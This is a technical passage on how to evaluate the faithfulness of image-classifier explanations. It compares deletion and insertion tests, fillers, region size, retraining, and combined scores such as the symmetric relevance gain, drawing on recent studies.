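Transformers raise another difficulty for explanations that rely on a network's internal features. In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (2026), Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict attributes of a bird's parts from the features at one part's location. With the pretrained transformer DINOv3, features from the wing predicted attributes of the head almost as well as features from the head itself. Some of this could reflect real correlations, since birds with a certain head often have a certain wing. To account for this, Aniraj and colleagues compared the results with those from a network that processed each part separately, and found that much of the information had leaked between parts.

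An explanation based on such features may attribute evidence to the head when it came from the wing. Covering and highlighting can expose this error because they operate on pixels. The audit in *Keeping Parts Honest* checks for it in classifiers that report how much evidence each part supplied. It measures how much of a part's evidence changes when the other parts are removed, and how much remains when the part itself is removed. A separate test has the network process each part without the other patches, and records accuracy before and after retraining.

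The table gives results in per cent for photographs of 200 bird species. The two evidence measures use the mean colour as filler. ProtoPNet and ProtoViT compare regions with learned examples, PDiscoFormer divides the bird into parts, and SOP processes groups of patches separately. IsoPartFormer, the paper's own model, also processes parts separately.

| Model | Evidence that changes without the other parts | Evidence that remains without the part | Normal accuracy | Parts processed separately | After retraining |
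|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 49.0 | 83.7 | 82.9 | 42.6 | 54.3 |
| ProtoViT | 9.8 | 82.5 | 82.5 | 0.7 | 15.4 |
| PDiscoFormer | 42.8 | 66.0 | 88.8 | 55.9 | 85.1 |
| SOP | 1.7 | 11.6 | 80.5 | 75.5 | 87.9 |
| IsoPartFormer | 0.0 | 5.9 | 92.6 | – | 91.9 |

ProtoViT's evidence behaves like an OR rule. A part's reported evidence hardly changes when only that part is visible, and most of it remains when only that part is hidden. The paper attributes the remaining evidence to leakage from the rest of the picture. The model might instead give a high score to almost any input. Running it on a fully hidden picture would show whether it does.

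The accuracy results combine two effects. A network may lose accuracy because the separate parts lack information, or because it never learned to process them separately. Retraining recovered 29 of the 33 points PDiscoFormer had lost, so its parts contained most of the necessary information, but the original network hadn't learned to use them without context. For ProtoViT, retraining recovered little. An ordinary transformer could also fail a highlighting test because it hasn't learned to use parts without context.

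IsoPartFormer lets parts interact only in pairs and reports each pair's contribution separately. On the bird pictures, it was only 0.7 points less accurate than the same model with unrestricted attention. Earlier in its development, adding the pairs raised accuracy by 0.8 points overall and by 2.9 points on the quarter of pictures where single parts were most ambiguous. At least for this task, a classifier can be accurate without relying on large, unreported combinations of parts.

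The paper also checked whether a part's reported contribution predicts the effect of removing it. The rank correlation between contribution and effect was 0.94 for IsoPartFormer and at most 0.34 for the six other models. The paper then deleted and inserted whole parts in the order of their reported contributions and measured the improvement over a random order. IsoPartFormer had the largest improvement on both tests, 15.7 points on deletion and 16.7 on insertion. The two tests ranked the seven models in the same order, except for ProtoPFormer and ProtoViT, which were near the bottom and changed order by less than a point. Since each explanation came from a different classifier, these rankings compare the classifiers as well as the explanations.

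## How much is hidden and what replaces it

Covering and highlighting can also disagree because of how the tester hides parts of the picture. One explanation may mark a larger area than another, and the filler that replaces the hidden parts may give one of them an advantage. Either effect can determine which explanation scores better, regardless of what the classifier relied on.

### Larger regions start ahead

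Suppose that revealing more of a picture never lowers the score of the predicted class. Adding another region to an explanation then can't worsen its result on either test. Covering leaves less of the picture visible, so the covering drop grows or stays the same. Highlighting shows more of it, so the highlighting drop shrinks or stays the same. In the original kingfisher example, the drops change as follows when the explanation grows from the beak to the whole picture:

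| Explanation | Covering drop | Highlighting drop |
|---|---|---|
| Beak | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Beak, plumage | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Beak, plumage, water | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Everything | 0.90 | 0.00 |

The last explanation gets the best result on both tests, but the reader learns nothing from it about what mattered. Real classifiers don't always satisfy the assumption, as shown by the label change from "ladybug" to "eft", but longer explanations still tend to have an advantage.

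Larger regions help a method on both tests, so differences in size tend to make the tests agree. A method that wins both may have won by pointing to more of the picture, so agreement is good evidence of faithfulness only if the regions have similar sizes. In the 2024 study of textual explanations, annotators could cover at most half of the picture with white rectangles. This limit rules out an explanation that names everything, but one method could still cover half the picture while another covered a tenth.

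A longer explanation may score better than a shorter one on only one of the two tests. Under the OR rule, naming the second region improves only the covering score, and under the AND rule it improves only the highlighting score. The resulting difference between the tests can look like a disagreement about faithfulness.

### Random regions and area budgets

Random control regions of the same area and shape can also correct for size. For covering, the excess drop is the drop from hiding S minus the average drop from hiding the random regions. For highlighting, the excess is v(S) minus the average score when only a random region is visible. If an explanation includes the whole image, the only region of equal area is the whole image, so both values are zero.

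In this invented example, the correction changes the winner of the covering test:

| Text | Share of the picture | Covering drop | Random regions | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| B | 40% | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

Text B has the larger drop, but text A's drop exceeds that of its random regions by more. Text A isn't necessarily the better explanation, because a large region has less room to outperform random ones. A random region covering 40% of the picture will, on average, hide about 40% of whatever the classifier relied on, compared with 10% for the smaller region. The correction can therefore penalize long explanations too much.

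An area budget avoids this problem by giving every explanation the same share of the picture, say 5, 10 and 20% in three runs. This is easy with heat maps, because the tester can lower the cut-off until the region is large enough. Deletion and insertion curves also compare equal areas at every step. With texts, someone has to rank the features so that the annotator can mark them in order until the budget runs out. A text that mentions only a small beak can't fill a 20% budget, and padding the region with other pixels would test a claim that the text didn't make. A fairer comparison would cut the longer text's region down to the area of the shorter text's region.

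A single budget can also favour one kind of explanation. When a picture contains several seals, part of one face may be enough to preserve the prediction, but a tester has to hide all the seals to destroy it. A budget of 5% might therefore be enough for highlighting but too small for any explanation to pass the covering test. Results for several budgets would show whether the budget affects which explanation scores best.

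### Area and shape in a study of photographs

Area and shape both complicate the results of a recent study of photographic composition. In *Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence*, Dadras, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to mark the regions that made a label such as "center", "diagonal" or "rule of thirds" apply to a photograph, for a total of 1,327 combinations of photograph and label. The study then covered the regions that most of the experts had marked and measured the effect on a ResNet-50 trained to recognise nine such labels.

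The filler was either a blurred copy of the photograph or its mean colour. A photograph can have several labels at once, so a flip here means that the label's probability fell below 0.5. The drops are measured in the classifier's raw score rather than its probability.

The table compares the experts' regions with other masks. One comes from U-Net, a segmentation network trained on a fourth person's annotations. Two others each combine up to three segments that an automatic tool outlined. The first of these uses the segments that best match the experts' regions, and the second uses segments that lie where annotators usually mark evidence for that label.

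| Mask | Share of the picture | Drop, blur | Drop, mean colour | Flips, blur | Flips, mean colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 28% | 1.02 | 2.03 | 10% | 21% |
| Random | 28% | 0.16 | 0.38 | 2% | 3% |
| Edge mask | 32% | 1.10 | 2.25 | 9% | 23% |
| U-Net | 32% | 1.16 | 2.80 | 12% | 28% |
| Segments matching the experts | 17% | 0.55 | 1.31 | 6% | 14% |
| Segments in the usual place | 39% | 0.71 | 1.75 | 7% | 19% |
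| Whole picture | 100% | 2.31 | 4.08 | 26% | 76% |

Hiding the whole picture lowered the score at least twice as much as hiding the experts' regions. Dadras and colleagues treat the whole picture as an upper control, not an explanation, but a benchmark that ranked explanations only by the size of the drop would put it first.

The segments in the usual place also had larger drops than those that matched the experts, but they covered more than twice as much of the picture. The paper cites the larger drops as evidence that the regions people select differ from those that affect the classifier. Size alone could also explain them. With the mean colour, the drop for each tenth of the picture covered was 0.45 for the segments in the usual place and 0.75 for those that matched the experts. This comparison is crude because drops don't grow in proportion to area.

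Mask size is a less convincing explanation for U-Net's lead over the experts. U-Net's masks covered 12% more area than the experts' masks. When blur replaced the hidden area, U-Net's drop was 14% larger, about what the extra area would suggest, but when the mean colour replaced it, the drop was 38% larger.

The random masks had the same area as the experts' regions but probably not the same shape. Elsewhere in the paper, a random mask is a random set of pixels instead of a solid region. If the covering test used the same kind, most hidden pixels would still have visible pixels around them, and a small drop would be unsurprising. The edge mask, a harder control, covered 15% more area than the experts' regions and caused slightly larger drops with both fillers. The experts' regions clearly beat the random masks, but the results don't show that they beat other sensible masks of the same size.

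### Sharp and spread-out heat maps

Deletion and insertion curves hide or reveal the same area for every heat map at each step, so total size can't explain why the two tests disagree, but the arrangement of the top-ranked pixels might. Novello and colleagues (2022) compared eleven methods on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with two versions of their own method bringing the total to twelve entries. On the network EfficientNet, RISE came first on insertion and ninth on deletion. Integrated Gradients, which adds up the classifier's gradients on the way from a black picture to the real one, came first on deletion and seventh on insertion.

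The table gives the areas for these two methods on all four networks.

| Network | Insertion (high is good): RISE | Integrated Gradients | Deletion (low is good): RISE | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.554 | 0.386 | 0.114 | 0.138 |
| VGG16 | 0.485 | 0.276 | 0.106 | 0.114 |
| EfficientNet | 0.439 | 0.248 | 0.113 | 0.078 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.443 | 0.258 | 0.115 | 0.096 |

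On EfficientNet, the methods differ by 0.191 on insertion, where the reported error margins are at most 0.009, and by 0.035 on deletion, where they are at most 0.005. Chance is therefore not a plausible explanation here, though it was for the swap between SAT and NLX-GPT in the 2024 study.

Novello and colleagues propose that deletion favors sharp maps, because removing the most important spots first makes the score drop quickly. They argue that insertion favors spread-out maps, because these also bring in useful secondary evidence. They use this to explain why RISE, whose maps are spread out, did best on insertion while their own method did better on deletion.

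Gomez and colleagues showed that concentrating a map's scores without changing their order leaves both curves unchanged. So if sharpness matters, it must matter through the ranking of pixels, not the size of the gaps between their scores. In this sense, the highest-ranked pixels in a sharp map form small, separate spots, while those in a spread-out map form one broad area, with lower-ranked pixels extending outwards from it.

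To test their idea, Novello and colleagues changed the grid on which their method computes its scores. They used MobileNetV2 and 1,000 pictures, and averaged the results over 27 runs with different numbers of samples and sampling methods. A cell takes up 2.8% of the picture in the coarsest grid shown here and 1% in the finest.

| Grid | Insertion (high is good) | Deletion (low is good) |
|---|---|---|
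| 6 by 6 | 0.402 | 0.097 |
| 9 by 9 | 0.354 | 0.092 |
| 10 by 10 | 0.340 | 0.090 |

As the grid became finer, deletion improved by 7% and insertion worsened by 15%. This is good evidence that the two curves reward different levels of detail, because both scores should have improved if finer maps were simply more accurate, and extra noise from estimating more cells should have worsened both.

This can't fully explain the results for RISE and Integrated Gradients, though. RISE used a 7 by 7 grid for every network, yet it beat Integrated Gradients on both tests for ResNet50 and VGG16, so the results must also depend on the classifier. EfficientNet and MobileNetV2 may combine regions differently, or scattered black pixels may disturb them more easily, which would improve the deletion scores of fine-grained maps. The scores aren't enough to distinguish these possibilities.

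### Smoothing a map

Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) found a similar trade-off when they removed noise from heat maps. Many convolutional networks shrink their internal maps with filters that move two positions at a time. Some positions are then multiplied by only some of the filter's weights, which can leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. One of the fixes shifts the gradient by one position in each direction and averages the four versions, without changing the classifier's predictions.

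Averaged over three ImageNet classifiers and several layers, this smoothing raised the insertion score by 0.84% and the deletion score, where lower is better, by 16.2%. Another fix, which replaced the shrinking steps with newly trained ones that imitate them, raised insertion by 2.14% and deletion by 11.8%. These results fit the claim that smoother maps score better on insertion and worse on deletion, although the insertion gains are small.

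Herdt and colleagues suggest instead that the way the filters move may make the classifier really depend on some pixels more than on their neighbours. If so, the checkerboard contained true information about the classifier, and smoothing made the map easier to read but less faithful. Deletion would then correctly penalise the smoothed map. Both this account and the sharpness account predict the same deletion result, so the scores don't support one over the other.

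The study also used grey as the filler for deletion and blur for insertion, so the trade-off may partly depend on the fillers. With the same pair of fillers, Grad-CAM, which produces coarse maps, scored 0.684 on insertion for a ResNet50, close to the best result of 0.706. On deletion, it scored 0.147, more than three times the best result of 0.044.

Coarse and fine-grained maps also had different strengths in the benchmark by Gevaert and colleagues. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM did better than the fine-grained method DeepSHAP on most measures. DeepSHAP did much better when scored by how few pixels a tester had to hide to change the prediction, as the sharpness account would suggest. But it also did much better on a covering test that hides whole segments, where fine detail within a segment can't help. So at least some of DeepSHAP's advantage must have come from ranking larger areas well.

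To remove the effect of detail, a tester could average all the heat maps over the same grid before running either test. If two methods still swap places, the level of detail isn't the reason. However, averaging may also remove correct fine detail from a map.

### What a filler leaves behind

A perfect filler would remove the evidence in the hidden area and add nothing. Gevaert and colleagues explain why three common fillers fall short:

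- The mean colour of the dataset barely changes a pixel that already had a similar colour, so a grey object on a darker background might survive.
- Random noise destroys the content better, but introduces fine grain that ordinary pictures don't have.
- Blur avoids the grain, but may leave some of the information in place.

How well blur removes evidence depends on what the classifier recognises. In the composition study, blurring the entire photograph changed only 26% of the predictions, while replacing it with the mean colour changed 76%. A blurred photograph still shows where the horizon is and whether the subject stands in the middle. If a tester highlighted a region against such a background, the classifier would often keep the label whichever region was in focus. Blur should work better when the classifier relies on fine detail, such as the markings that separate two species of bird.

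The outline of the mask can also carry information. Suppose a tester covers a heron with white paint exactly up to its outline. The long neck and legs are still recognisable as a white silhouette, so the classifier may still predict "heron", and the covering drop may be small even though the explanation was right. Highlighting has the opposite problem, because a heron cut out along its outline has the same silhouette, which may help preserve the prediction even if the plumage inside it is not enough. A rectangle around the bird would hide the outline but also include some background.

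The filler can also suggest another class. A white rectangle might look like snow or a sheet of paper and lower the heron's probability for reasons unrelated to the missing evidence. This makes the drop too large in both tests, so the explanation looks better on covering and worse on highlighting. A mask that accidentally preserves the prediction has the opposite effect.

Differences in mask shape could therefore reverse the ranking of two equally faithful explanations from one test to the other. If one method produces tight outlines and another produces scattered dots that disturb the classifier, the outlines would have an advantage on highlighting and the dots would have an advantage on covering. To check for this, a tester could restrict both methods to the same kind of mask, such as rectangles or cells of a fixed grid.

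### Why the filler affects highlighting more

If a region takes up 10% of the picture, covering it replaces that 10% with filler, while highlighting it replaces the other 90%, so the highlighting score can depend more on the filler.

The published scores for RISE on a ResNet50 are consistent with this. Petsiuk and colleagues started insertion from a blurred picture and reported an area of 0.727, while Novello and colleagues started from black and reported 0.554. For deletion, both studies replaced pixels with a constant value, and the areas were nearly the same, 0.108 and 0.114. The studies used different pictures and software, so the filler may not be the only reason for the gap in insertion scores. Even so, insertion scores from two papers aren't comparable unless the starting pictures match.

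Gevaert and colleagues compared fillers more directly, using 256 ImageNet pictures. For each heat-map method, they checked whether the pictures that scored high with one filler also scored high with another. The table shows the average rank correlations, where 1 means the pictures come in the same order with both fillers.

| Test | Mean colour and blur | Mean colour and noise | Blur and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
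| Deletion | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Insertion | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Fewest pixels to hide to change the prediction | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Fewest pixels to show to restore it | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Switching between the mean colour and blur changed insertion little, but switching to noise changed it a lot. Deletion changed less, partly because both curves stop at 15% of the pixels, which leaves the insertion pictures mostly filler and the deletion pictures mostly intact. The scores are also raw class scores, which vary from picture to picture. A nearly complete picture that started with a high score will probably keep a fairly high one whatever the filler, and this raises the correlations for deletion.

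Picard and colleagues found that the filler changed the deletion ranking of methods greatly and the insertion ranking much less. This need not contradict the results above, because they compared methods with each other, while the correlations are across pictures within one method. Noise could raise the insertion scores of some pictures and lower those of others for all methods alike, which would leave the ranking of the methods unchanged. So there is good evidence that the filler affects highlighting scores more than covering scores, but not that it more often changes which method scores best.

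The filler doesn't always change the order of the masks. In the composition study, the mean colour roughly doubled the drops compared with blur, but the seven masks in the table had the same order by average drop under both fillers. The order changed only for flips, where the experts' regions were slightly ahead of the edge mask under blur and slightly behind it under the mean colour.

### Retraining on masked pictures

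If unfamiliar pictures are the problem, one answer is to make them familiar. Gevaert and colleagues describe a procedure called ROAR, short for Remove And Retrain, which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2018. It adds retraining to the deletion test:

1. Use the heat maps to find the top-ranked pixels in the pictures of a dataset.
2. Replace these pixels with the mean colour.
3. Train the model again on the altered pictures, so that it can learn that the mean colour carries no information.
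4. Measure the performance of the retrained model, then repeat the procedure with more pixels removed.

A large fall in performance supports the heat maps. The model has already been exposed to the filler, so the fall is less likely to be due to the filler being unfamiliar.

The main objection to ROAR is that it no longer tests the classifier the heat maps were meant to explain. Suppose kingfishers can be recognised by the beak or by the plumage, but a particular network has learned to use only the beak, so a heat map that highlights the beak is correct. Suppose also that covering the beaks lowers this network's accuracy on kingfishers from 90% to 20%, but a new network trained on the covered pictures learns to use the plumage and reaches 88%. One would conclude from ROAR that the beak hardly mattered. That is true of the dataset, because the plumage provides the same information, but false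 of the original network.

Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their benchmark for this reason. They also point out that a retrained model may not learn to ignore the filler, because the shape or position of the masked area can be informative. If the heat maps always trace the bird, the new network can learn to recognise kingfishers and herons by the shape of the masked area. It would then do well even with all the plumage and beaks removed, so accurate heat maps would get a bad score.

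The highlighting version would keep only the top-ranked pixels and retrain the classifier. Carter and colleagues ran a test of this kind with 5% of the pixels, and the pixels' positions may have leaked information there too. Such a leak makes the selected pixels look better in the highlighting version but worse in the removal version.

Retraining is still useful for finding out why a classifier failed on masked pictures, as it was for PDiscoFormer and its separate bird parts. But a good result after retraining doesn't show that an explanation of the original network was faithful.

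A compromise would be to train a classifier from the beginning on pictures with randomly placed masks, then explain and test that same classifier. Masked test pictures would resemble its training data, and the shapes of the random masks would reveal nothing about the class because they wouldn't depend on the picture. But this requires training the classifier, and the results wouldn't apply to an existing one. Masks made from real heat maps might also have shapes that random masks rarely have.

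### Switching off activations

Chanchal and colleagues try to avoid both fillers and retraining. Their 2025 method, Activation-Deactivation, leaves the picture unaltered and blocks the hidden area inside the network. In the version for convolutional networks, it works as follows:

1. Feed the full picture into the network together with a mask that has the value 1 for visible pixels and 0 for hidden ones.
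2. After each convolution, calculate what share of the inputs to each activation was visible.
3. Set the activation to zero if this share isn't above a threshold τ, and leave it unchanged otherwise.
4. Use the activations that remain as the visible area for the next layer.

If a 3 by 3 pixel filter on the border of the hidden area spans three visible pixels and six hidden ones, the visible share is 1/3. The activation is then kept if τ is 0 but not if τ is 0.5. When everything is visible, the method doesn't change the network's output. LayerMask, an earlier method for masking inside a network, doesn't guarantee this.

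Activations that stay on at the border between visible and hidden pixels can also carry information from the hidden ones, which Chanchal and colleagues call leakage. Under their rule, a τ of 0 switches off only the activations with no visible input, so it allows the most leakage, yet they use it in all their experiments and describe it as the strictest setting. Leakage is worse when the hidden pixels are scattered, because many filters then cover both hidden and visible pixels. The method is therefore better suited to the solid regions of a text explanation than to a scattered heat map.

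The experiments used three convolutional networks and 150 pictures from each of three datasets. For each picture, the researchers searched for a minimal sufficient set of pixels, either with Activation-Deactivation or with one of four fillers, and pasted the set onto 100 plain backgrounds of different colours. In most cases, the sets found with Activation-Deactivation preserved the prediction on more backgrounds than the sets found with fillers. None of the four fillers was consistently best. For the network RegNetY, the lowest and highest pixel values gave similar results on two ImageNet datasets, while zero worked best on PASCAL VOC.

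A plain background is an easy test because the classifier gives it nearly equal probabilities for every class, so even weak evidence can decide the label. The result still supports the claim that these sets depend less on a particular filler.

How the rest of the picture was hidden also changed which pixels appeared sufficient. Chanchal and colleagues measured the overlap between sets with the Dice score, which is 0 if two sets share no pixels and 1 if they are identical. Sets found with different fillers scored 0.56 to 0.78 against each other, but only 0.2 to 0.47 against the sets from Activation-Deactivation. The fillers may share a bias, or Activation-Deactivation may have one, and the overlap scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

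Zero is also a chosen replacement value when a method sets activations to it. Convolutional networks often use zeros for inactive features and for padding at the edge of a picture, so zeros inside the network are probably less disruptive than a black box in a photograph. But a large area in which every feature is zero may be unusual for the network. The method also requires access to the network's internals, and the current version doesn't work for transformers.

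A tester can instead fill the gap with an image generator, as Cohen and colleagues did for covering. This gives more natural pictures but, as Chanchal and colleagues object, adds another black box to the test. In computer-generated scenes, a tester could delete the beak from the model of the bird and render the picture again, which would leave no hole to fill. But the result would apply to a classifier of artificial birds, and a bird without a beak might be as unfamiliar to it as a grey patch.

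Comparisons between ways of hiding must control for area, just as comparisons between explanations must. Chanchal and colleagues also checked whether a set found with one network preserved the prediction in another. A simplified version of LayerMask did very well, but its sets were on average 242% larger than the next largest ones, and the other networks recognised the pictures because most of each picture was still there.

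## Whether to report one score or two

Covering and highlighting can rank explanations differently even when the regions have equal sizes and the filler works well. One response is to treat the methods as tests of different properties and run both. Researchers who take this view disagree about whether to merge the two results into one score.

### Necessary and sufficient causes

In logic, x is necessary for y exactly when y is sufficient for x. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) points out that causes don't work this way. It uses two separate probabilities, which start from opposite situations:

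- The probability that x is a necessary cause of y applies to cases where both occurred. It is the chance that y would not have occurred without x.
- The probability that x is a sufficient cause of y applies to cases where neither occurred. It is the chance that y would have occurred with x.

Covering resembles the first, because it removes the mentioned region from the full picture, and highlighting resembles the second, because it adds the region to an empty picture. The parallel is loose, since each test uses one picture and one filler rather than a population of cases, but it explains why a good result on one test doesn't guarantee a good result on the other.

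### How far the rankings agree

Gevaert and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which Tomsett and colleagues correlated the scores from several tests of heat maps. The scores depended heavily on the filler and on whether the tester hid the most or the least important pixels first. The tests all aimed to measure accuracy, but they seemed to measure different properties. Gevaert and colleagues reached the same conclusion in a larger comparison of 14 explanation methods on 8 datasets, ranging from 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits to ImageNet. They also found that results on one dataset didn't necessarily carry over to another. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) similarly caution that tests developed on ordinary photographs may be unsuitable for satellite and aerial images. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, note that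 different ways of altering pixels produce conflicting rankings.

A weak correlation between two tests doesn't prove that they measure different properties, because noise also weakens correlations. If two tests measured the same property, but each was so noisy that its results correlated at only 0.5 when it was repeated on new pictures, the two tests would also correlate with each other at about 0.5. A tester therefore needs to know how well each test's results correlate across repeated runs before interpreting a weak correlation between the two.

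How closely the two scores agree also depends on which explanation methods are compared. *POLY-CAM* (Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer, 2022) compared eleven class activation maps, which are heat maps built from a network's internal activations, such as Grad-CAM, on 2,000 ImageNet pictures. The rank correlation between the insertion and deletion results, calculated from the rounded areas in the paper, is 0.68 for VGG16 and 0.90 for ResNet50. Methods based directly on gradients don't fit this pattern. They did better on deletion than the paper's own method, but two of them, Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient, did very poorly on insertion.

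This may explain why Petsiuk and colleagues got the same ranking from both tests in 2018, since all four of their methods produce fairly coarse maps. Results from 2026 are also mixed. Deletion and insertion ranked seven classifiers almost identically in *Keeping Parts Honest*, but different methods scored best on the two tests in the segmentation study by Sakib and colleagues.

### Insertion minus deletion

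Englebert and colleagues combine the two tests by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area, so a higher result is better. They use a blurred copy of the picture as the filler in both tests. The table shows some of their results for VGG16.

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Score-CAM | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
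| Zoom-CAM | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Poly-CAM, combined version | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.46 |

Zoom-CAM and Poly-CAM tie because each leads by 0.01 on one test. This tie is harmless, but others can hide a failure. Suppose method A has an insertion area of 0.55 and a deletion area of 0.20, while method B has 0.45 and 0.10. Insertion minus deletion is 0.35 for both. If a random order of pixels scores 0.20 on both tests, method A does no better than chance on deletion, while method B beats chance on both tests.

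For a single region, the difference is v(S) − v(N without S). It is closely related to the two contributions defined earlier, C for covering and G for highlighting:

C + G = v(S) − v(N without S) + v(N) − v(nothing)

The last two terms are the same for every explanation of a picture, so the difference ranks explanations in the same order as the average of C and G. This average is the Shapley value of the region when the rest of the picture counts as one other contributor.

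The difference therefore does not reflect C − G, which measures how the region interacts with the rest of the picture. In the earlier example of an explanation that names one of two regions, the average of C and G is 0.5 under the AND, OR and additive rules alike. This helps someone who wants a ranking that doesn't depend on how regions combine, but it is a serious loss for someone who wants to know whether the classifier had backup evidence.

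Englebert and colleagues encountered this problem when building their own heat maps. One version of Poly-CAM weights each activation map by the confidence that remains when only the area it marks is visible, and another by the confidence lost when that area is hidden. The second version marked an object's surroundings more often. Their explanation is that surroundings can't identify the object by themselves, but hiding them makes the classifier less confident. They conclude that a single heat map can't properly represent both kinds of importance. The version that tied with Zoom-CAM adds the two measurements, so it is not surprising that it did well on a score that also combines them.

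Subtraction also gives the test with the wider spread of scores more influence on the ranking. In the 2022 comparison by Novello and colleagues, RISE's lead over Integrated Gradients on insertion for EfficientNet was more than five times its deficit on deletion. RISE therefore has the higher difference, 0.326 against 0.170, even though Integrated Gradients has the better average rank on the two tests, 4 against 5. Dividing each score by its standard deviation across methods would give the tests similar weight, but adding or removing a method could then change the order of the others.

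### The symmetric relevance gain

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, give a better argument for the difference, which is that it reduces the influence of the filler. They hide patches of the picture in two orders, most important first and least important first. With the same filler and a complete run, the second order has the same area as insertion. If R is the average area for a random order, then:

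covering gain = R − deletion area

highlighting gain = insertion area − R

symmetric relevance gain = covering gain + highlighting gain = insertion area − deletion area

R cancels out of the sum, which matters because R depends strongly on the filler. An image generator fills gaps with realistic content, so the classifier still recognises many pictures with random parts replaced, and R is high. If R is 0.6, the covering gain can be at most 0.6 and the highlighting gain at most 0.4. A filler that confuses the classifier might lower R to 0.2. The limits would then be 0.2 and 0.8, but the sum's limit is 1 in both cases.

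Blücher and colleagues tried 40 set-ups, combining five fillers, four patch counts and two versions of ResNet50. In each, they ranked several standard heat-map methods and a random order on 100 ImageNet pictures. The table shows how many different rankings they got, and how much the score of one method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), varied between set-ups.

| Measure | Different rankings | Variance of LRP's score |
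|---|---|---|
| Covering gain | 17 | 0.0110 |
| Highlighting gain | 23 | 0.0128 |
| Symmetric relevance gain | 7 | 0.0005 |

The seven remaining rankings differed only in the order of neighbouring methods near the bottom. Rankings from either test alone were much less stable. In one example with three methods, Integrated Gradients came first on covering and last on highlighting when the filler came from random training pictures, but these positions swapped when the filler came from a generator.

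The experiments also support the explanation in terms of R. The average gap between the methods' curves correlated with R at 0.88 for covering and −0.92 for highlighting. So covering separated the methods best with fillers that left the classifier fairly confident, and highlighting did so with fillers that confused it.

This is good evidence that the sum is less sensitive to the filler, but a consistent ranking isn't necessarily correct. Listing the methods alphabetically would also give the same ranking every time. Some of the variation in the single-test rankings may also come from near ties, since each ranking used only 100 pictures. The sum also can't distinguish a method that does fairly well on both tests from one that does very well on one and badly on the other.

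Blücher and colleagues then used the sum to compare methods on pictures divided into 25 patches. PredDiff, which covers one patch at a time, scored 0.33. ArchAttribute, which reveals one patch at a time in an otherwise hidden picture, scored 0.25. Shapley values, which average a patch's effect over many combinations of visible patches, scored highest of the three, at 0.47. Part of their lead came from using the same filler to make the heat map and to test it, but they still scored 0.40 with the least favourable filler.

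Publishing the insertion and deletion areas next to their difference requires no extra runs of the classifier and keeps the stability of the combined score. Testing random orders as well gives R and therefore the two separate gains, from which readers can see when a method has failed one test.

### Requiring one region to pass both tests

A sum lets a strong result on one test make up for a weak result on the other. Kelly and Chockler propose a stricter rule. They call a region complete if highlighting it preserves the prediction, covering it changes the prediction, and no smaller region within it does both. Their algorithm approximates such a region as follows:

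1. Rank the pixels with ReX or another heat-map method.
2. Start with two pictures, one fully hidden and one fully visible.
3. Take the pixels in order of importance. Reveal each one in the first picture and hide it in the second.
4. Stop when the first picture has the original label with at least the required confidence and the second picture has a different label.

An optional second algorithm adds pixels to the region so that the classifier's confidence matches the original to four decimal places. It adds more high-ranking pixels if the confidence from the region alone is too low, and low-ranking ones if it is too high. Kelly and Chockler call these adjustment pixels and the result a 1-complete explanation.

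For the picture of a washbasin, the smallest sufficient region gave a confidence of only 0.04, while the complete region gave 0.757, higher than the 0.6 for the full picture. When the complete region was hidden, the ResNet50 predicted "toilet seat". Adding the adjustment pixels lowered the confidence to 0.6 and increased the region to 82% of the picture.

The next table shows average region sizes for three classifiers and three datasets. The percentages for Grad-CAM's sufficient regions are based on an assumed image size of 224 by 224 pixels.

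| Source of the ranking | Sufficient region | 1-complete region |
|---|---|---|
| ReX | 4% | 53% |
| LIME | 14% | 54% |
| Grad-CAM | 5% on ResNet50, 61% on Swin-T | 59% |

These figures don't show that a region must usually fill half the picture to pass both tests, because much of the increase may come from matching the confidence exactly. The washbasin's adjustment pixels, for example, counted against its label. The paper plots the sizes of complete regions before this step but gives no average for them. The 1-complete sizes are also too similar to help much in judging which heat map is better, whereas the sufficient sizes differ widely. Even the complete regions may contain pixels that neither test requires, since the algorithm keeps every pixel above the stopping point.

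The label the network gives the covered picture can be more informative than the size of the region. In a photograph of a colobus monkey, the complete region included the muzzle, and the ResNet50 predicted "guenon", another monkey, when this region was covered. This suggests that the region helped the network tell the two kinds of monkey apart, while the rest of the picture was enough to identify a monkey.

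### Between sufficient and necessary

A region doesn't simply pass or fail if the tester looks at probabilities instead of labels. Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2024), in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, search for a region of limited size that minimises

α × |v(N) − v(S)| + (1 − α) × |v(N without S) − v(nothing)|

The first term is the probability that highlighting fails to preserve the prediction. The second is how far the prediction for the covered picture remains from the prediction for an empty one. The weight α ranges from 0, where only necessity counts, to 1, where only sufficiency counts. In tests on tables with ten features, the best set of features changed with α.

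If the total is ε, the first gap can be at most ε/α and the second at most ε/(1 − α). With equal weights and a total of 0.05, neither gap can exceed 0.10. A region with a nearly perfect total must therefore do well on both tests, but one with a mediocre total may have failed one of them. The same applies to the difference v(S) − v(N without S), which ranks regions in the same order as the equally weighted total as long as both partly hidden pictures score between the empty picture and the full one.

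Bharti and colleagues also prove that if one region is sufficient and another is necessary, within a small tolerance, and both remain so when more pixels are added, then the two regions must overlap. Some region then passes both tests, and it is at least as large as the larger of the two but smaller than their combined sizes.

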